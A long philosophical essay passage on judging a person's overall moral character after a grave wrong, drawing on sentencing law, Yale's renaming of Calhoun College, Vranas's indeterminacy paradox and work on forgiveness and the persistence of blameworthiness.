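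We might instead keep separate accounts for acts and persons. In the account of acts, nothing offsets the murder. The firefighter owes his uncle's family as much as any other murderer would and is just as liable to punishment. His good deeds count only in the account of what sort of person he is. This explains why it would be outrageous for him to mention his rescues as an excuse, but reasonable for his sister to mention them when someone calls him a monster. We would still have to decide whether he is a good man, and either accept that a murderer could be one or bring back a limit on what good deeds can offset in the account of persons.

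### Good and bad records in sentencing

Sentencing courts often consider an offender's past, but they count crimes more readily than good deeds. Hessick points out that American trials have the opposite bias, since the rules of evidence generally keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury but allow the defence to present evidence of good character. At sentencing, every American jurisdiction treats earlier crimes as a reason for a longer sentence, while few explicitly treat military service or charitable work as a reason for a shorter one. North Carolina is an exception, as its sentencing statute lists honourable discharge from the armed forces and good character as mitigating factors. The imbalance extends beyond the offender's past. In *Towards a Theory of Mitigation* (2016), Hessick and Berman counted only 25 provisions in the federal sentencing guidelines that required judges to lower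 the offence level, against hundreds that required them to raise it.

Hessick starts from Andrew Ashworth's suggestion that if a factor lengthens a sentence, its opposite should shorten it. The opposite of a factor is different from its absence. Using a gun makes a robbery worse, but a robber who didn't use one has committed an ordinary robbery and deserves no reduction. Similarly, a clean record is neutral, and the opposite of a past crime is a good deed that goes beyond ordinary duty. Hessick concludes that a system that counts past crimes should also count good deeds, unless there is a principled reason to treat them differently.

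Hessick considers six possible reasons for counting past crimes but not good deeds at sentencing. She thinks only one might work, which is that past crimes help to predict future ones. There is little research on whether good deeds predict anything, although a 1993 New York study found that veterans returned to prison at less than 80 percent of the rate of similar non-veterans. But she doubts that prediction is the real explanation, because age, education and employment also predict reoffending, and the federal guidelines discouraged judges from using them.

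Ashworth opposes giving credit for good deeds, which he calls "social accounting". He thinks courts should sentence offenders for the offence, not for their lives as a whole. Hessick replies that earlier convictions, like good deeds, are facts about the offender and not the offence. That is a good reply to someone who wants to count only convictions. But courts could also treat the two consistently by ignoring both, as some retributivists would prefer, and Hessick does not try to show that courts should count either.

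Hessick also accepts that good deeds matter more in some cases than in others. One federal court thought it would be proper to consider Mother Teresa's good works if she had tried to buy an illegal green card for one of her sisters. Hessick contrasts this with the case of a serial killer who occasionally volunteered in a soup kitchen, whose good deeds would not seem to reduce the punishment he deserves. The firefighter's case is harder to judge because his crime was serious and he also did a great deal of good.

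Ordinary people seem reluctant to give credit for good deeds. *Extralegal Punishment Factors* (Robinson, Jackowitz and Bartels, 2012) surveyed 423 people, 173 in Chicago and 250 online. Participants read about five crimes, ranging from the theft of an electric drill to an abduction and murder, and chose a punishment for each. They then learned further facts, one at a time, and said whether each should change the punishment.

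About half the participants learned that the offender had volunteered nearly every weekend for a year at a homeless shelter and a soup kitchen. This changed the punishment in only 15 percent of responses, and in 7.4 percent of those about the murder. People who reduced the sentence took off roughly a quarter on average. By comparison, when an offender felt sincere remorse soon after the crime, apologised and turned himself in, the punishment changed in 60.5 percent of responses, and in 40.1 percent of those about the murder.

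Bad character made little difference either. When participants learned that the offender was an avowed racist whose racism had played no part in the crime, 17 percent of responses changed. Participants showed little enthusiasm for weighing the whole record, but their responses don't support counting only the bad side of a person's character either. Robinson and colleagues did not test earlier convictions, because the law already counts them. A year of weekends in a soup kitchen is also much less than dozens of rescues, and people who refuse to shorten a murderer's sentence may still think better of him for his good deeds.

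Federal sentencing policy on good deeds has changed several times. In 1988 a judge in Maryland gave a defendant a lighter sentence because of his exemplary military record. After this and similar decisions, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines, adopted a policy that military, civic and charitable service was "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a judge should go outside the recommended range. Judges could go below the range for good works only if they were exceptional, and judges disagreed about the standard of comparison. Some compared an executive's charity work with that of other executives convicted of similar crimes and found it ordinary.

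After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, judges relied more and more on the general sentencing statute, which allows them to consider a wider range of information about a defendant, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025). Effective 1 November 2025, the Commission removed the separate step in which judges considered both departures from the guidelines and policy statements about personal characteristics. The Commission said this "does not limit the information courts may consider". Judges can therefore still consider good works under the statute, but they have no set amount to deduct for them, whereas earlier convictions still raise the recommended range by a formula. The change may make little difference in practice. The National Law Review reports that in the 2024 fiscal year judges used the statute to go outside the range in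 32 percent of cases and departures in only 4 percent.

New South Wales has moved towards excluding good character from sentencing altogether. It already had a "special rule" that prevented child sexual offenders from relying on their good character if it had helped them to commit the offence. Even someone who believes in weighing the whole record can easily defend this rule, because a good reputation used to gain access to victims is part of the crime. The Greens, a minor party, reported in *‘Good’ character removed as a consideration in sentencing for sexual offences* that in May 2026 parliament ended the use of good character as a mitigating factor for sexual offences. Amendments kept it available for vulnerable people. On the same day, the government said it would try again to abolish it for all crimes.

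The second bill passed the upper house on 4 June, according to O'Brien Solicitors' *NSW to Abolish Good Character as a Sentencing Factor*. When the law firm AC Law Group described it in *NSW has introduced reforms to the 'good character' as a sentencing factor*, it was not yet in force because the government still had to set a starting date. In September 2026, the Premier of Tasmania (2026) announced that the state's lower house had passed a similar bill, which would stop good character references from reducing adults' sentences for serious offences.

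The NSW Government gave two main reasons for abolition. Victims find it traumatic to hear a court describe the offender as a person of good character, and some offenders are better able than others to produce evidence of good character. Neither reason implies that good deeds are irrelevant to what someone is like. A wealthy offender may collect references more easily than a poor one who has done just as much good, but that is a problem with the evidence a court sees. Harrison (2026), a member of parliament, said in a speech on the *Crimes (Sentencing Procedure) Amendment (Good Character at Sentencing) Bill 2026*, the first of the two bills, that courts would still be able to "assess the whole person". It is not obvious how a court can do that if it may not reduce a sentence for the good the person has done.

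### The principal legacy test

An institution that has honoured someone has to decide what to do if it comes to see part of that person's record as shameful. In 2016 a committee at Yale, led by the legal historian John Fabian Witt, proposed principles for deciding whether to rename a building. The committee began with a strong presumption against renaming, then asked whether a principal legacy of the person was fundamentally at odds with the university's mission, and whether people had seriously contested that legacy in the person's own time and place. It also asked why the university had chosen the name, and whether the building played a substantial part in forming a community.

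This test uses the whole record but doesn't add up the good and the bad. The committee looked for a person's principal legacies, the main things they had left behind. A person can have more than one, and a good one does not automatically cancel a bad one. Lesser faults don't count, however many there are, so Martin Luther King's infidelities would not count against him.

Yale applied the principles to John C. Calhoun, who graduated in 1804 and became a senator and vice president of the United States. He was also one of the most influential defenders of slavery, and told the Senate in 1837 that it was "a positive good". Yale named a residential college after him in the early 1930s, and in April 2016 its president, Peter Salovey, announced that Yale would keep the name. After the committee reported, Salovey asked three advisers to apply its principles, and they recommended a change. In February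 2017 Yale renamed the college after Grace Murray Hopper, a computer scientist and naval officer who had studied there.

Salovey and the university's trustees concluded that Calhoun's defence of slavery and white supremacy was a principal legacy and that it conflicted with Yale's mission. Some of his contemporaries, including some at Yale, had contested that defence. The name mattered more on a residential college than it might have elsewhere, because students live there and belong to it throughout their degrees. Calhoun's public career was hard to count separately in his favour, because he had used his offices and talents to defend slavery. Salovey said this distinguished him from other people whose names are on Yale's buildings, who were eminent for other reasons.

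The firefighter's case is different because his rescues owed nothing to the murder. If a city had named a fire station after him, both the rescues and the murder might be principal legacies, and the test provides no way to weigh one against the other. The city could remove his name without deciding that he was a bad man, since an honour also presents someone as an example. It could also keep the name of a much worse man if his wrongs had stayed private and had not affected public life.

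## The view that most people fit no overall moral grade

Vranas argues that for most people no method of weighing the good against the bad could produce a correct overall judgement, because there isn't one to find. He calls his argument the indeterminacy paradox:

1. Most people would behave deplorably in many situations and admirably in many others.
2. Anyone who would do so is neither good, bad nor in between.
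3. Therefore most people are neither good, bad nor in between.

Vranas calls people who fit the first step fragmented, and people with no place on the scale from good to bad indeterminate. Even someone who knew everything about an indeterminate person would have no overall grade to give. In the same way, a mathematician who knew every term of the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on couldn't find a limit, because the sequence never settles towards any number.

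### What makes a person fragmented

Vranas calls behaviour deplorable if it is seriously blameworthy, and admirable if it is highly praiseworthy, which requires going beyond one's duty. A fragmented person does or would behave deplorably in one open list of situations and admirably in another. An open list contains indefinitely many situations of many different kinds, so a thousand nearly identical situations would not be enough.

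By this definition, neither the firefighter's murder nor his rescues show that he is fragmented. The murder is a single act, and the rescues all happened in one kind of situation. These acts matter to Vranas's argument only as signs of what the firefighter would do in other situations. Even the impurity conception, as Vranas defines it, condemns people for deplorable behaviour across an open-ended list of situations, not for one act. Vranas's own view allows that a good person may behave deplorably in a few situations.

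What a person would do in situations that never arise also matters to whether he is good or bad. Vranas imagines a man who stays out of bars because he knows he would start shooting people there, and who avoids being alone with little girls because he knows he would molest them. The man may never do anything deplorable, but he isn't good. Vranas compares him to a soldier who would be a coward in every dangerous situation except one. The soldier may deserve a medal for how he acted in that situation, but he isn't brave. In the same way, whether the firefighter is a bad man depends partly on what he would do in situations he has never faced.

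### The experiments

Vranas's evidence comes from social psychology. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man in the next room an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The man was working with Milgram and the shocks were fake, but he complained about his heart, withdrew his consent at 150 volts, screamed, and fell silent after 330. In the version Vranas uses, 65 percent of the 40 participants went to 450 volts, and 80 percent went at least halfway. About 80 percent of participants later said they had been confident that the shocks were real. Vranas multiplies the two 80 percent figures and concludes that about 64 percent behaved deplorably.

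Vranas considers several excuses for obeying. Participants may have trusted the scientist, but the screams should have made them doubt his moral judgement. Nothing terrible would have happened to them if they had refused. The man was never hurt, but Vranas asks us to imagine that the machine had delivered real shocks without the experimenter's knowledge. Obeying would then clearly have been deplorable, and the participants would have had exactly the same reasons to stop as they had in the actual experiment.

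In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and colleagues set up a mock prison at Stanford, with 12 young men as guards and 12 as prisoners. The guards made prisoners clean toilets with their bare hands and didn't let them use a toilet at night. Only about a third of the guards were consistently cruel, but Zimbardo reported that every guard was abusive at some point. Vranas therefore holds that all of them behaved deplorably.

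People did much better in other experiments. In one, a woman on a beach would ask someone nearby to watch her things, and a man would then walk off with her radio. All 10 people she asked ran after the thief and stopped him. In a restaurant, all 8 people who had agreed to watch a suitcase did the same. Vranas thinks this went beyond their duty, since they could have followed the thief and shouted instead of risking a fight. When the woman had asked only for a light, 4 of 36 people on the beach and 1 of 8 in the restaurant stopped the thief. In a larger study in a university corridor, about 76 percent of 176 people who had agreed to watch someone's belongings intervened.

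### How many people are fragmented

These experiments involved different people, so Vranas has to estimate how many people would behave both deplorably and admirably. He averages the Milgram and Stanford figures to get 82 percent for deplorable behaviour. For admirable behaviour, he averages the 76 percent with 62.5 percent from an experiment in which students risked electrocution to help a technician, and gets about 69 percent. If 82 percent of people would behave deplorably in many situations and 69 percent would behave admirably in many others, at least 51 percent would do both, because the two figures add up to 151 percent, which is 51 points more than the whole population.

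Vranas reaches a higher figure by assuming that people who often behave deplorably don't always do so. If they behave deplorably in 91 percent of the relevant situations, they must make up about 90 percent of the population to produce an average of 82 percent. Similar reasoning raises the share who would often behave admirably to about 81 percent. At least 71 percent of people (90 + 81 − 100) then belong to both groups. But the 91 percent is only the midpoint between 82 and 100, and Vranas has no direct evidence for it.

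Later criticism has weakened the Stanford figure most. In 2019 the researcher Thibault Le Texier reported, from the study's archives, that the organisers had given the guards precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners. Vranas had already answered the milder objection that the guards did what they thought the experimenters expected. He pointed out that the worst abuse happened at night, when the guards thought nobody was watching. Although the instructions don't excuse the guards' cruelty, they make the study weaker evidence that most people would become cruel simply by being put in charge of prisoners. Without the Stanford figure, Vranas's method gives about 59 percent. Without his assumption about the 91 percent and its counterpart for admirable behaviour, the minimum falls to 33 percent, which is no longer a majority.

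The Milgram figure is more reliable. Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in most versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks stopped earlier on average than those who did not. This undermines Vranas's multiplication, which assumes that believers were as likely to obey as everyone else. But if 80 percent obeyed and 80 percent believed, at least 60 percent did both, so the figure would drop much further only if fewer people believed in the shocks than Vranas thinks. In a variant with a puppy that received real shocks, 20 of 26 participants obeyed to the end.

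Westra warns in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* that many of the old experiments on helping were too small by current standards, although he thinks the overall pattern could survive even if many of them fail to replicate. The evidence as a whole makes it plausible that a great many people are fragmented, but it doesn't establish that most are.

### Why a fragmented person might have no grade

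The second step of the paradox depends on how fragmented people should be judged overall. Vranas sorts the possible answers by whether they require good people, bad people or both to be consistent.

| Conception | Could someone who would behave deplorably in many situations be good? | Could someone who would behave admirably in many situations be bad? | What is a fragmented person? |
|---|---|---|---|
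| Consistency | No | No | Neither good, bad nor in between |
| Averaging | Yes | Yes | Good, bad or in between, depending on the balance |
| Impurity | No | Yes | Bad |

The consistency conception's least obvious claim is that fragmented people aren't in between good and bad. Vranas compares them to a lake with many very hot areas and many very cold ones, which has no overall temperature, not even a mild one.

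He also gives a formal argument, which starts from the premise that if one person behaves much better than another in many situations and much worse in many others, neither is better overall. For example, he compares a model parent who is a tyrannical employer with a tyrannical parent who is a model employer.

Suppose Ana is fragmented. Suppose also that Ben is a bad person who behaves deplorably wherever Ana behaves admirably and does nothing especially good or bad anywhere else. Ana does much better than Ben where she behaves admirably and much worse than him where she behaves deplorably so, by the premise, she is not better than him. Good people and people in between are better than any bad person, so Ana is neither good nor in between.

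Grace behaves admirably in every situation where Ana behaves deplorably, and unremarkably in all other situations. We can grant that Grace is good. Ana does much better than Grace in the situations where Ana behaves admirably, so by the premise Grace is not better than Ana. But a good person is better than any bad person, so Ana isn't bad, which leaves her with no overall grade.

Vranas illustrates this with student papers that receive separate scores for reasoning and originality, each from −5 to +5. A paper is good if both scores are at least +3 and bad if both are −3 or lower. One paper is better than another only if both its scores are higher. A paper with +4 for reasoning and −4 for originality isn't better than a bad paper with −3 for both, because its originality is worse, so it can't be good or in between. It isn't worse than a good paper with +3 for both, because its reasoning is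 better, so it can't be bad either.

The analogy shows that the position is coherent, but a teacher who adds the two scores would give the paper 0 and see no difficulty. A supporter of averaging can likewise reject the premise about comparisons, which says that once both differences are large, it doesn't matter which is larger. Vranas accepts this, but it is hard to believe when one person's wrongs are enormous.

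### Schitler

Vranas tests his view on Schitler, an imaginary dictator who organises the murder of several million people but would also behave admirably in a wide and open-ended range of situations. Besides being kind to his family, Schitler would, for example, risk his life to help a stranger who is being electrocuted. The consistency conception implies that he is not a bad person, and the premise about comparisons even implies that he is no worse than some good people.

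Vranas admits that it is counterintuitive to deny that Schitler is bad. He replies that Schitler isn't good either, and that someone can be much more bad than good without being bad. He compares Schitler to a person who is a genius at some things and hopeless at many others, and says it would be inaccurate to call that person stupid. This is not very convincing, because we can call Schitler bad without forgetting his good side, just as we can call a film bad while praising its music.

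Vranas's other defence is that the alternatives have unwelcome results too. Under the impurity conception, someone whose wrongs are only mildly deplorable counts as bad, even if they would behave heroically in far more situations. Under the averaging conception, someone can be good despite being extremely cruel in many situations, if they do enough good in others.

A weak impurity conception avoids all these results. On this conception, people are bad if they would behave extremely deplorably in an open list of situations, but milder wrongs don't guarantee badness. Vranas grants this for the sake of argument and points out that it barely affects his conclusion, because few people are like Schitler. If most people are fragmented, most could still be indeterminate.

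But if Schitler is bad, the formal argument fails, because its premise about comparisons implies that no fragmented person is bad. Vranas would then have to rely on the intuition that less extreme people have no grade. A supporter of averaging could ask why the size of a wrong should settle Schitler's grade but not the grades of less extreme people.

The weak impurity conception doesn't settle the firefighter's case either. Poisoning an uncle for his house is extremely deplorable, but it is one act, and on this view the firefighter is bad only if he would do comparable things in many different situations.

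### Replies from defenders of character

Vranas's argument is part of a wider movement, situationism, whose supporters hold that behaviour depends more on the situation, and less on the person, than people usually assume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, very few psychologists today would accept the claims situationists made in psychology's earlier disputes. Gilbert Harman and John Doris started the debate in philosophy around 2000, and virtue ethics was a main target.

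One reply is that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought, so experiments in which most people fail don't threaten their theories. This defends virtue as an ideal but gives no reason to call ordinary people good. Christian Miller thinks people do have stable traits, but he also denies that most people are virtuous or vicious. He thinks most have mixed traits, such as a tendency to help when they feel guilty and to hold back when they fear embarrassment.

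Westra offers a more optimistic reply. Observers agree fairly well about who is honest or kind, but they should often disagree if most people had mixed traits that our ordinary words for virtues and vices don't fit. In studies of students who knew each other well, people's ratings of their own honesty and humility correlated at 0.52 to 0.54 with another person's ratings of them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement increases as people get to know each other better, which shared stereotypes would not explain. Other people's ratings also help predict how fairly someone will divide money in an experiment.

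Westra adds that most of the helping experiments involve strangers, while people usually judge one another by how they treat family, friends and colleagues. Someone who ignores a stranger may still drive a neighbour to hospital. Vranas answers a similar objection by arguing that behaviour matters to character because it is significant, whether or not the situation is ordinary. He asked 32 students about a best friend who would refuse them easy help in an unlikely emergency, such as a flood or a war, and 26 said this would be relevant to their assessment of the friend's character.

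Even if Westra is right, he has defended judgements of particular traits, not overall grades. Everyone who knows the firefighter might agree that he is brave and greedy without agreeing on whether he is good.

### Judging a particular person

The paradox leaves open whether we can identify the minority who do have a grade. Most people don't have green eyes, but we can easily tell who does. Vranas (2009) argues in *Against Moral Character Evaluations* that we are almost never justified in believing that someone is good or bad, even if we turn out to be right. He compares this to believing that your lottery ticket will win.

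On his view, one observed act should barely change the probability that a person is fragmented, because it shows the person in only one of an enormous number of possible situations. This argument also relies on studies of behavior such as children's cheating and students' punctuality, which found low correlations between people's conduct in different situations. It is not obvious that the correlations would also be low for murder.

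If Vranas's argument holds, someone who learns about the poisoning should still think the firefighter is probably indeterminate, and so should not call him bad. They may say he is not good, but Vranas thinks we are almost always justified in saying that about anyone. He would replace overall judgements with local ones, which cover a limited range of situations. For example, we might trust the firefighter at a fire but not with an inheritance. Vranas thinks local judgements would also help people avoid situations that bring out the worst in themselves and others.

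### Measuring overall goodness

Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, ask whether anyone could build a "moralometer", an accurate test of how good a person is overall. They reject the strongest forms of situationism. They also point out that overall goodness could exist even if a person's virtues were unrelated to one another. It could be a summary like socioeconomic status, which can combine income, education and occupation without assuming that rich people are well educated.

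Grading someone overall would still require a way to weigh different kinds of conduct. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether someone who kills a dog is better or worse than someone who fails to prevent the deaths of two dogs. They doubt that such questions always have exact answers, but think rough comparisons are possible in extreme cases. Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, even if Stalin had some virtues and King some vices. The firefighter is harder to place because both his best and his worst acts are extreme.

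People may also judge by different standards. Suppose Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho but less pure and less respectful of authority. A judge who cares only about compassion and fairness will rank Abigail higher, while a judge who counts all four qualities may prefer Chien-Ho. Researchers could impose a single standard, but then they would have to defend a disputed moral theory.

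Good information about a person's character is scarce too. People know themselves best but tend to judge themselves too favourably. In one study, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. Friends are also biased in a person's favour, so the ideal informant is someone who knows the person well but doesn't particularly like them.

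Watching what people do avoids some of these problems, but Sun and Schwitzgebel think single acts are unlikely to represent a person's overall goodness. Killing someone or heroically saving a life may reveal a great deal, but such acts are too rare to help rank the vast majority of people. That rarity makes it hard to build a test for everyone, but it doesn't stop us from judging the firefighter, who has done both. The murder he committed may reveal a lot about what he would do for money, but it reveals much less about how he treats his friends and nothing about how much weight to give each.

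Sun and Schwitzgebel expect any practical measure of general moral goodness to have at best a small to medium correlation with how good people really are, so it would misjudge many individuals. Someone who condemns the firefighter's whole character because of one act uses much less information than such a measure would. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend narrower questions, which are often more useful. A fire department deciding whether to employ the firefighter after prison would need to know whether he might steal from houses or endanger his colleagues, and it could investigate both without deciding whether he is a good man.

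## The view that the act is condemned and the person left open to change

Vranas would stop calling the firefighter bad because the man probably has no overall grade. Other people refuse to pass a final verdict on him even if he does have a grade. They condemn the poisoning without reservation and think he should answer for it, but they deny that it settles what kind of person he is. Bryan Stevenson, an American lawyer who has spent his career defending prisoners on death row, gave the best-known statement of this view in his memoir *Just Mercy* (2014). He wrote that each of us is more than the worst thing we have ever done.

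### What Stevenson's claim could mean

The claim that a person is more than their worst act is literally true even of someone with no good side. A man who has tortured fifty people is more than the worst of those crimes, since he also committed the other forty-nine. The claim is a reason against writing anyone off only if it means something further, perhaps about people's dignity, the evidence of their character or their capacity to change.

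Stevenson's work suggests that he has dignity in mind, and in a 2012 talk he said that the law must respect the basic dignity even of someone who has killed. In *Separating the sinner from the sin* (2022), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, the legal philosopher Khomotso Moshikaro describes dignity as an equal moral status that people have simply because they are human. He gives the example of South Africa's Constitutional Court, which abolished the death penalty in the 1990s. Several of its judges reasoned that the right to life rests on dignity, so the state may not kill anyone, however terrible the crime. This reasoning would protect the firefighter from execution, but someone could accept it and still think him thoroughly evil. Moshikaro thinks people can justly feel contempt for someone who has organised a genocide, although they still may not torture him.

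If Stevenson's sentence is a claim about evidence, it means that one act is too small a sample of a person's conduct to show what he is like. That may be true of the firefighter, but it can't be true of each of us, because some people's worst acts are typical of them. Bob, for example, often tortures children.

Read as a claim about change, the view would mean that even the worst people can become better, which Kant also believed. But a bad person who could become good is still bad now. Someone who holds the impurity conception can therefore accept the claims about dignity and change, and has to dispute only the claim about evidence.

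### Forgiving the person and condemning the act

People who forgive a wrong often say they have separated the wrongdoer from what he did. Forgiving differs from excusing because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an excuse implies that the person was not to blame.

In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001), Hieronymi sets a test for any account of how a victim can forgive a person and still condemn the act. She thinks of resentment as a protest, which the victim must give up while keeping three beliefs: that the act was seriously wrong, that the wrongdoer is a person others can expect better of, and that the victim ought not to suffer such treatment. A victim who shrugs that these things happen all the time has given up the first belief, and one who says "you really can't expect any better of her" has given up the second. Taking a pill that removed the resentment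 wouldn't be forgiveness either, because the victim's view of the matter would not have changed.

In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy argues that a wrongdoer's repentance can justify forgiveness. On his account, the wrongdoer sends the victim an insulting message, roughly that the victim doesn't count. Someone who repents withdraws that message and joins the victim in condemning the act. Hieronymi similarly argues that an unretracted wrong continues to threaten the victim's standing, and that an apology removes the threat.

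Hampton thinks a wrongdoer can be forgiven without repenting. The forgiver can go on condemning both the act and the bad traits behind it while coming to see the wrongdoer as more than those traits. Lucy Allais compares forgiveness to wiping a slate clean. The victim still believes that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer was to blame, but no longer holds it against him in how she feels about him.

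A critic can object that some acts express a person's will so fully that they can't be separated from the person. Erin Kelly writes in *What is an excuse* (2018) that to blame someone is to trace a wrong to "a standing aspect" of their character, dispositions or personhood. The firefighter wanted the house more than he wanted his uncle to live, and he acted on that preference for months. If a forgiver sets aside the act, the preference and the greed, it isn't clear who is left for her to forgive. Moshikaro makes a similar objection to the advice to hate the sin but love the sinner, which he traces to Augustine. He thinks we can learn something about a person from a serious enough act, and that a single perjury could make someone a liar.

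Murphy can answer this objection better than Hampton can. He needs to deny only that the firefighter still stands behind the poisoning, and can accept that it was fully the firefighter's own act. Hampton has to find a person behind the firefighter's bad traits even while the firefighter still has them. Allais can avoid the difficulty by saying that forgiveness is a change in the victim's feelings and not a discovery about the wrongdoer. Riedener holds that to forgive is to stop caring, partly out of goodwill, that the person is blameworthy, which also doesn't require separating the person from the act. But if forgiveness is a change in the victim, it gives nobody else a reason to think better of the firefighter.

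*The Slate does not need Wiping* criticises Allais's definition as too rigid. A daughter who forgives her father's killer may still feel angry on the anniversary of the death, and it would be odd to tell her that she hasn't really forgiven him.

### Whether blameworthiness lasts for ever

Murphy's account depends on what repentance can change. People can forgive only someone who is to blame, but blaming that person seems to be the right response, so it can seem that forgiveness is never right. Khoury, in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, replies that people can forgive someone who *was* blameworthy and has become less so by repenting. Several philosophers deny that repentance can make someone less blameworthy. Oliver Hallich points out that a remorseful rapist is still the person who committed the rape, and that nothing he does now can undo it.

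Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, accept that it will always be true that a rapist was blameworthy when he acted. But they argue that this doesn't make him equally blameworthy today, just as having been a fast swimmer doesn't make someone fast for life. To conclude that he is, their opponents must also assume that being the same person is enough to keep someone blameworthy.

They test this assumption against the two main accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological account, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The psychological account, which Derek Parfit developed, starts from direct connections, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, or between a belief and the same belief a year later. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share enough of these connections, and Parfit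 thought half as many as nearly everyone has from one day to the next would be enough. You have few direct connections with yourself at the age of two, but you are the same person because an unbroken chain of strongly connected stages leads back to that child. On either account, a person can survive the loss of everything distinctive about their mind.

Khoury and Matheson then imagine Leon, a ruthless conquistador who at 30 drinks from a well that lets him live for more than 500 years. He massacres the native inhabitants of an island. His mind changes gradually, as other people's do, until at 530 he is a moral saint who doesn't remember the massacre and has none of the attitudes that led to it. He is the same person on both accounts, but Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer blameworthy, because to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to him, and the saint has no flaws. He may still owe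 compensation if he profited from the massacre.

They conclude that blameworthiness depends on how far the relevant parts of the wrongdoer's psychology persist. For Khoury, these are the attitudes that the act expressed. The wrongdoer's blameworthiness fades only as these attitudes do, however many years go by. Charity work makes no difference in itself, though it can be evidence that someone has changed. Khoury also denies that a fickle person could escape blame overnight, because deep values are tied to many other beliefs, feelings and habits.

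Leon's case is less helpful than it looks, because he has lost his memory as well as his vices. People who repent remember what they did and regard it as their own act. Many readers may excuse the saintly Leon because he seems to be a different person, and that reason would not apply to a murderer who repents.

Clarke's *Still Guilty* defends the opposite view, that blameworthiness is permanent. His argument in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* is that someone guilty of an offence stays guilty of it. He thinks nobody could truthfully say, "I was guilty of that offence, but now I am innocent of it." Since a guilty person is to blame, and a person who is to blame is blameworthy, he concludes that blameworthiness lasts too.

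Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, replies that someone who becomes blameworthy need not remain so, just as a dangerous bear stops being dangerous when it loses its claws and teeth. He describes a thief who has apologised, paid compensation, reformed and been forgiven by her victim, and asks what blame could still fit her. She owes nothing more, and people can trust her again. Telling her, "You did something wrong but now you've rectified that wrong and redeemed yourself," wouldn't sting, and Matheson thinks real blame must be able to sting.

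Clarke answers that a third person who knows all this might still want to tell the thief what he thinks of the theft before carrying on as if nothing had happened. Doing so seems petty after a theft but quite reasonable after a murder, if the third person is the victim's brother. Matheson limits his conclusion to minor wrongs and leaves open whether blameworthiness for an atrocity can end. Clarke also objects that if repentance has already ended someone's blameworthiness, a victim who stops blaming him is only correcting an error, not forgiving him.

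The dispute matters less for judgements of character than it might seem. Clarke points out that people usually blame someone for a particular act but admire him for what he is like overall, so he can become more or less admirable. Even if the firefighter will always be to blame for the poisoning, his character can improve.

### A murder at 20, judged at 60

Suppose a man poisoned his uncle for a house when he was 20, served a long prison sentence and is now 60. He might have turned out in one of three ways. The penitent man gave the house to his uncle's children, told them everything they wanted to know, and would be horrified by the same temptation today. The unchanged man regrets only that he was careless, and would do it again if he could get away with it. The third man lost interest in money long ago and wouldn't kill for it now, but he has hardly thought about his uncle since the trial.

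| Question | Penitent | Unchanged | Drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would he do it again? | No | Yes, if it were safe | No |
| Is he still blameworthy, on the view of Khoury and Matheson? | Much less than he was, or not at all | As much as ever | Less, but only as far as the old attitudes have gone |
| On Clarke's view? | As much as ever | As much as ever | As much as ever |
| On Fazeli's view? | Not if prison was the harm he deserved | Not if prison was the harm he deserved | Not if prison was the harm he deserved |
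| Does he give his victims Murphy's reason to forgive? | Yes | No | No |

Fazeli argues in a doctoral dissertation that a wrongdoer stops being blameworthy once he receives the harm he deserves, and that if he never receives it, he remains blameworthy even after death. This makes sense of the idea that serving a prison sentence settles a debt. But it would treat a penitent killer and an unchanged one alike, although the unchanged one would kill again, so we can't use it to judge what either man is like.

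The murder doesn't make the penitent a bad man now, since he no longer has the dispositions that led to it. The unchanged man still has them, so he is still a bad man after forty years, even though he could become better. If he has had no rich relatives in that time, his harmless years are weak evidence that he has changed.

The drifter's case shows why repentance matters even to people who care only about character. He has lost his greed, but he barely thinks about having killed his uncle. He still seems callous, and callousness was part of what made the murder possible.

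In real life it is hard to tell the three men apart. Khoury and Matheson mention an old man living quietly in Canada who turns out to have been a Nazi guard half a century earlier. They think people feel ambivalent about him partly because nobody can be sure how much he has changed. Time alone is some evidence of change, and they cite a 2016 study of personality between the ages of 14 and 77 as a sign that many people change a great deal. But a change in personality could leave someone just as greedy as before.

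### Reputation and labels

It is easy to misjudge people, so it matters how much harm this does. In *The Morality of Reputation and the Judgment of Others*, Oderberg argues that a good reputation is so valuable that it is usually wrong to think badly of people, even if they are bad and the evidence is sufficient. A reputation is what others generally think of someone's character. A good one brings trust and fair treatment, and it is often harder to recover than lost money. It benefits even a bad person, because people tend to live up to what others expect of them. Oderberg therefore thinks a false good opinion of someone is better than a true bad one.

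He also argues that we should presume people to be good. He defines bad people as those who habitually violate many basic moral norms, and he thinks society couldn't function if most people were like that. He compares judging someone to drawing from a sack of objects, 51 percent "bingles" and 49 percent "bongles", that are extremely hard to tell apart. The difficulty of proving that an object is a bongle, he says, turns a weak presumption that it is a bingle into a strong one.

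This doesn't follow if the presumption is about what is probably true. The chance of a bongle is still 49 percent, and the difficulty of checking is a reason to suspend judgement. Oderberg replies that his rules are only for judging people bad. The presumption then works like the presumption of innocence in a criminal court, which protects people from a harmful mistake without implying that most defendants are innocent.

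Oderberg allows many exceptions. People may judge notorious wrongs, such as those for which a court has convicted someone. They may also reveal a public official's dishonesty and warn a likely victim, but only about the faults that affect her. So nobody wrongs the firefighter by calling him a murderer after his trial. By Oderberg's definition, though, one murder would not make him a bad man, because he has no habit of wrongdoing. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a single act can be bad enough to make someone a bad person.

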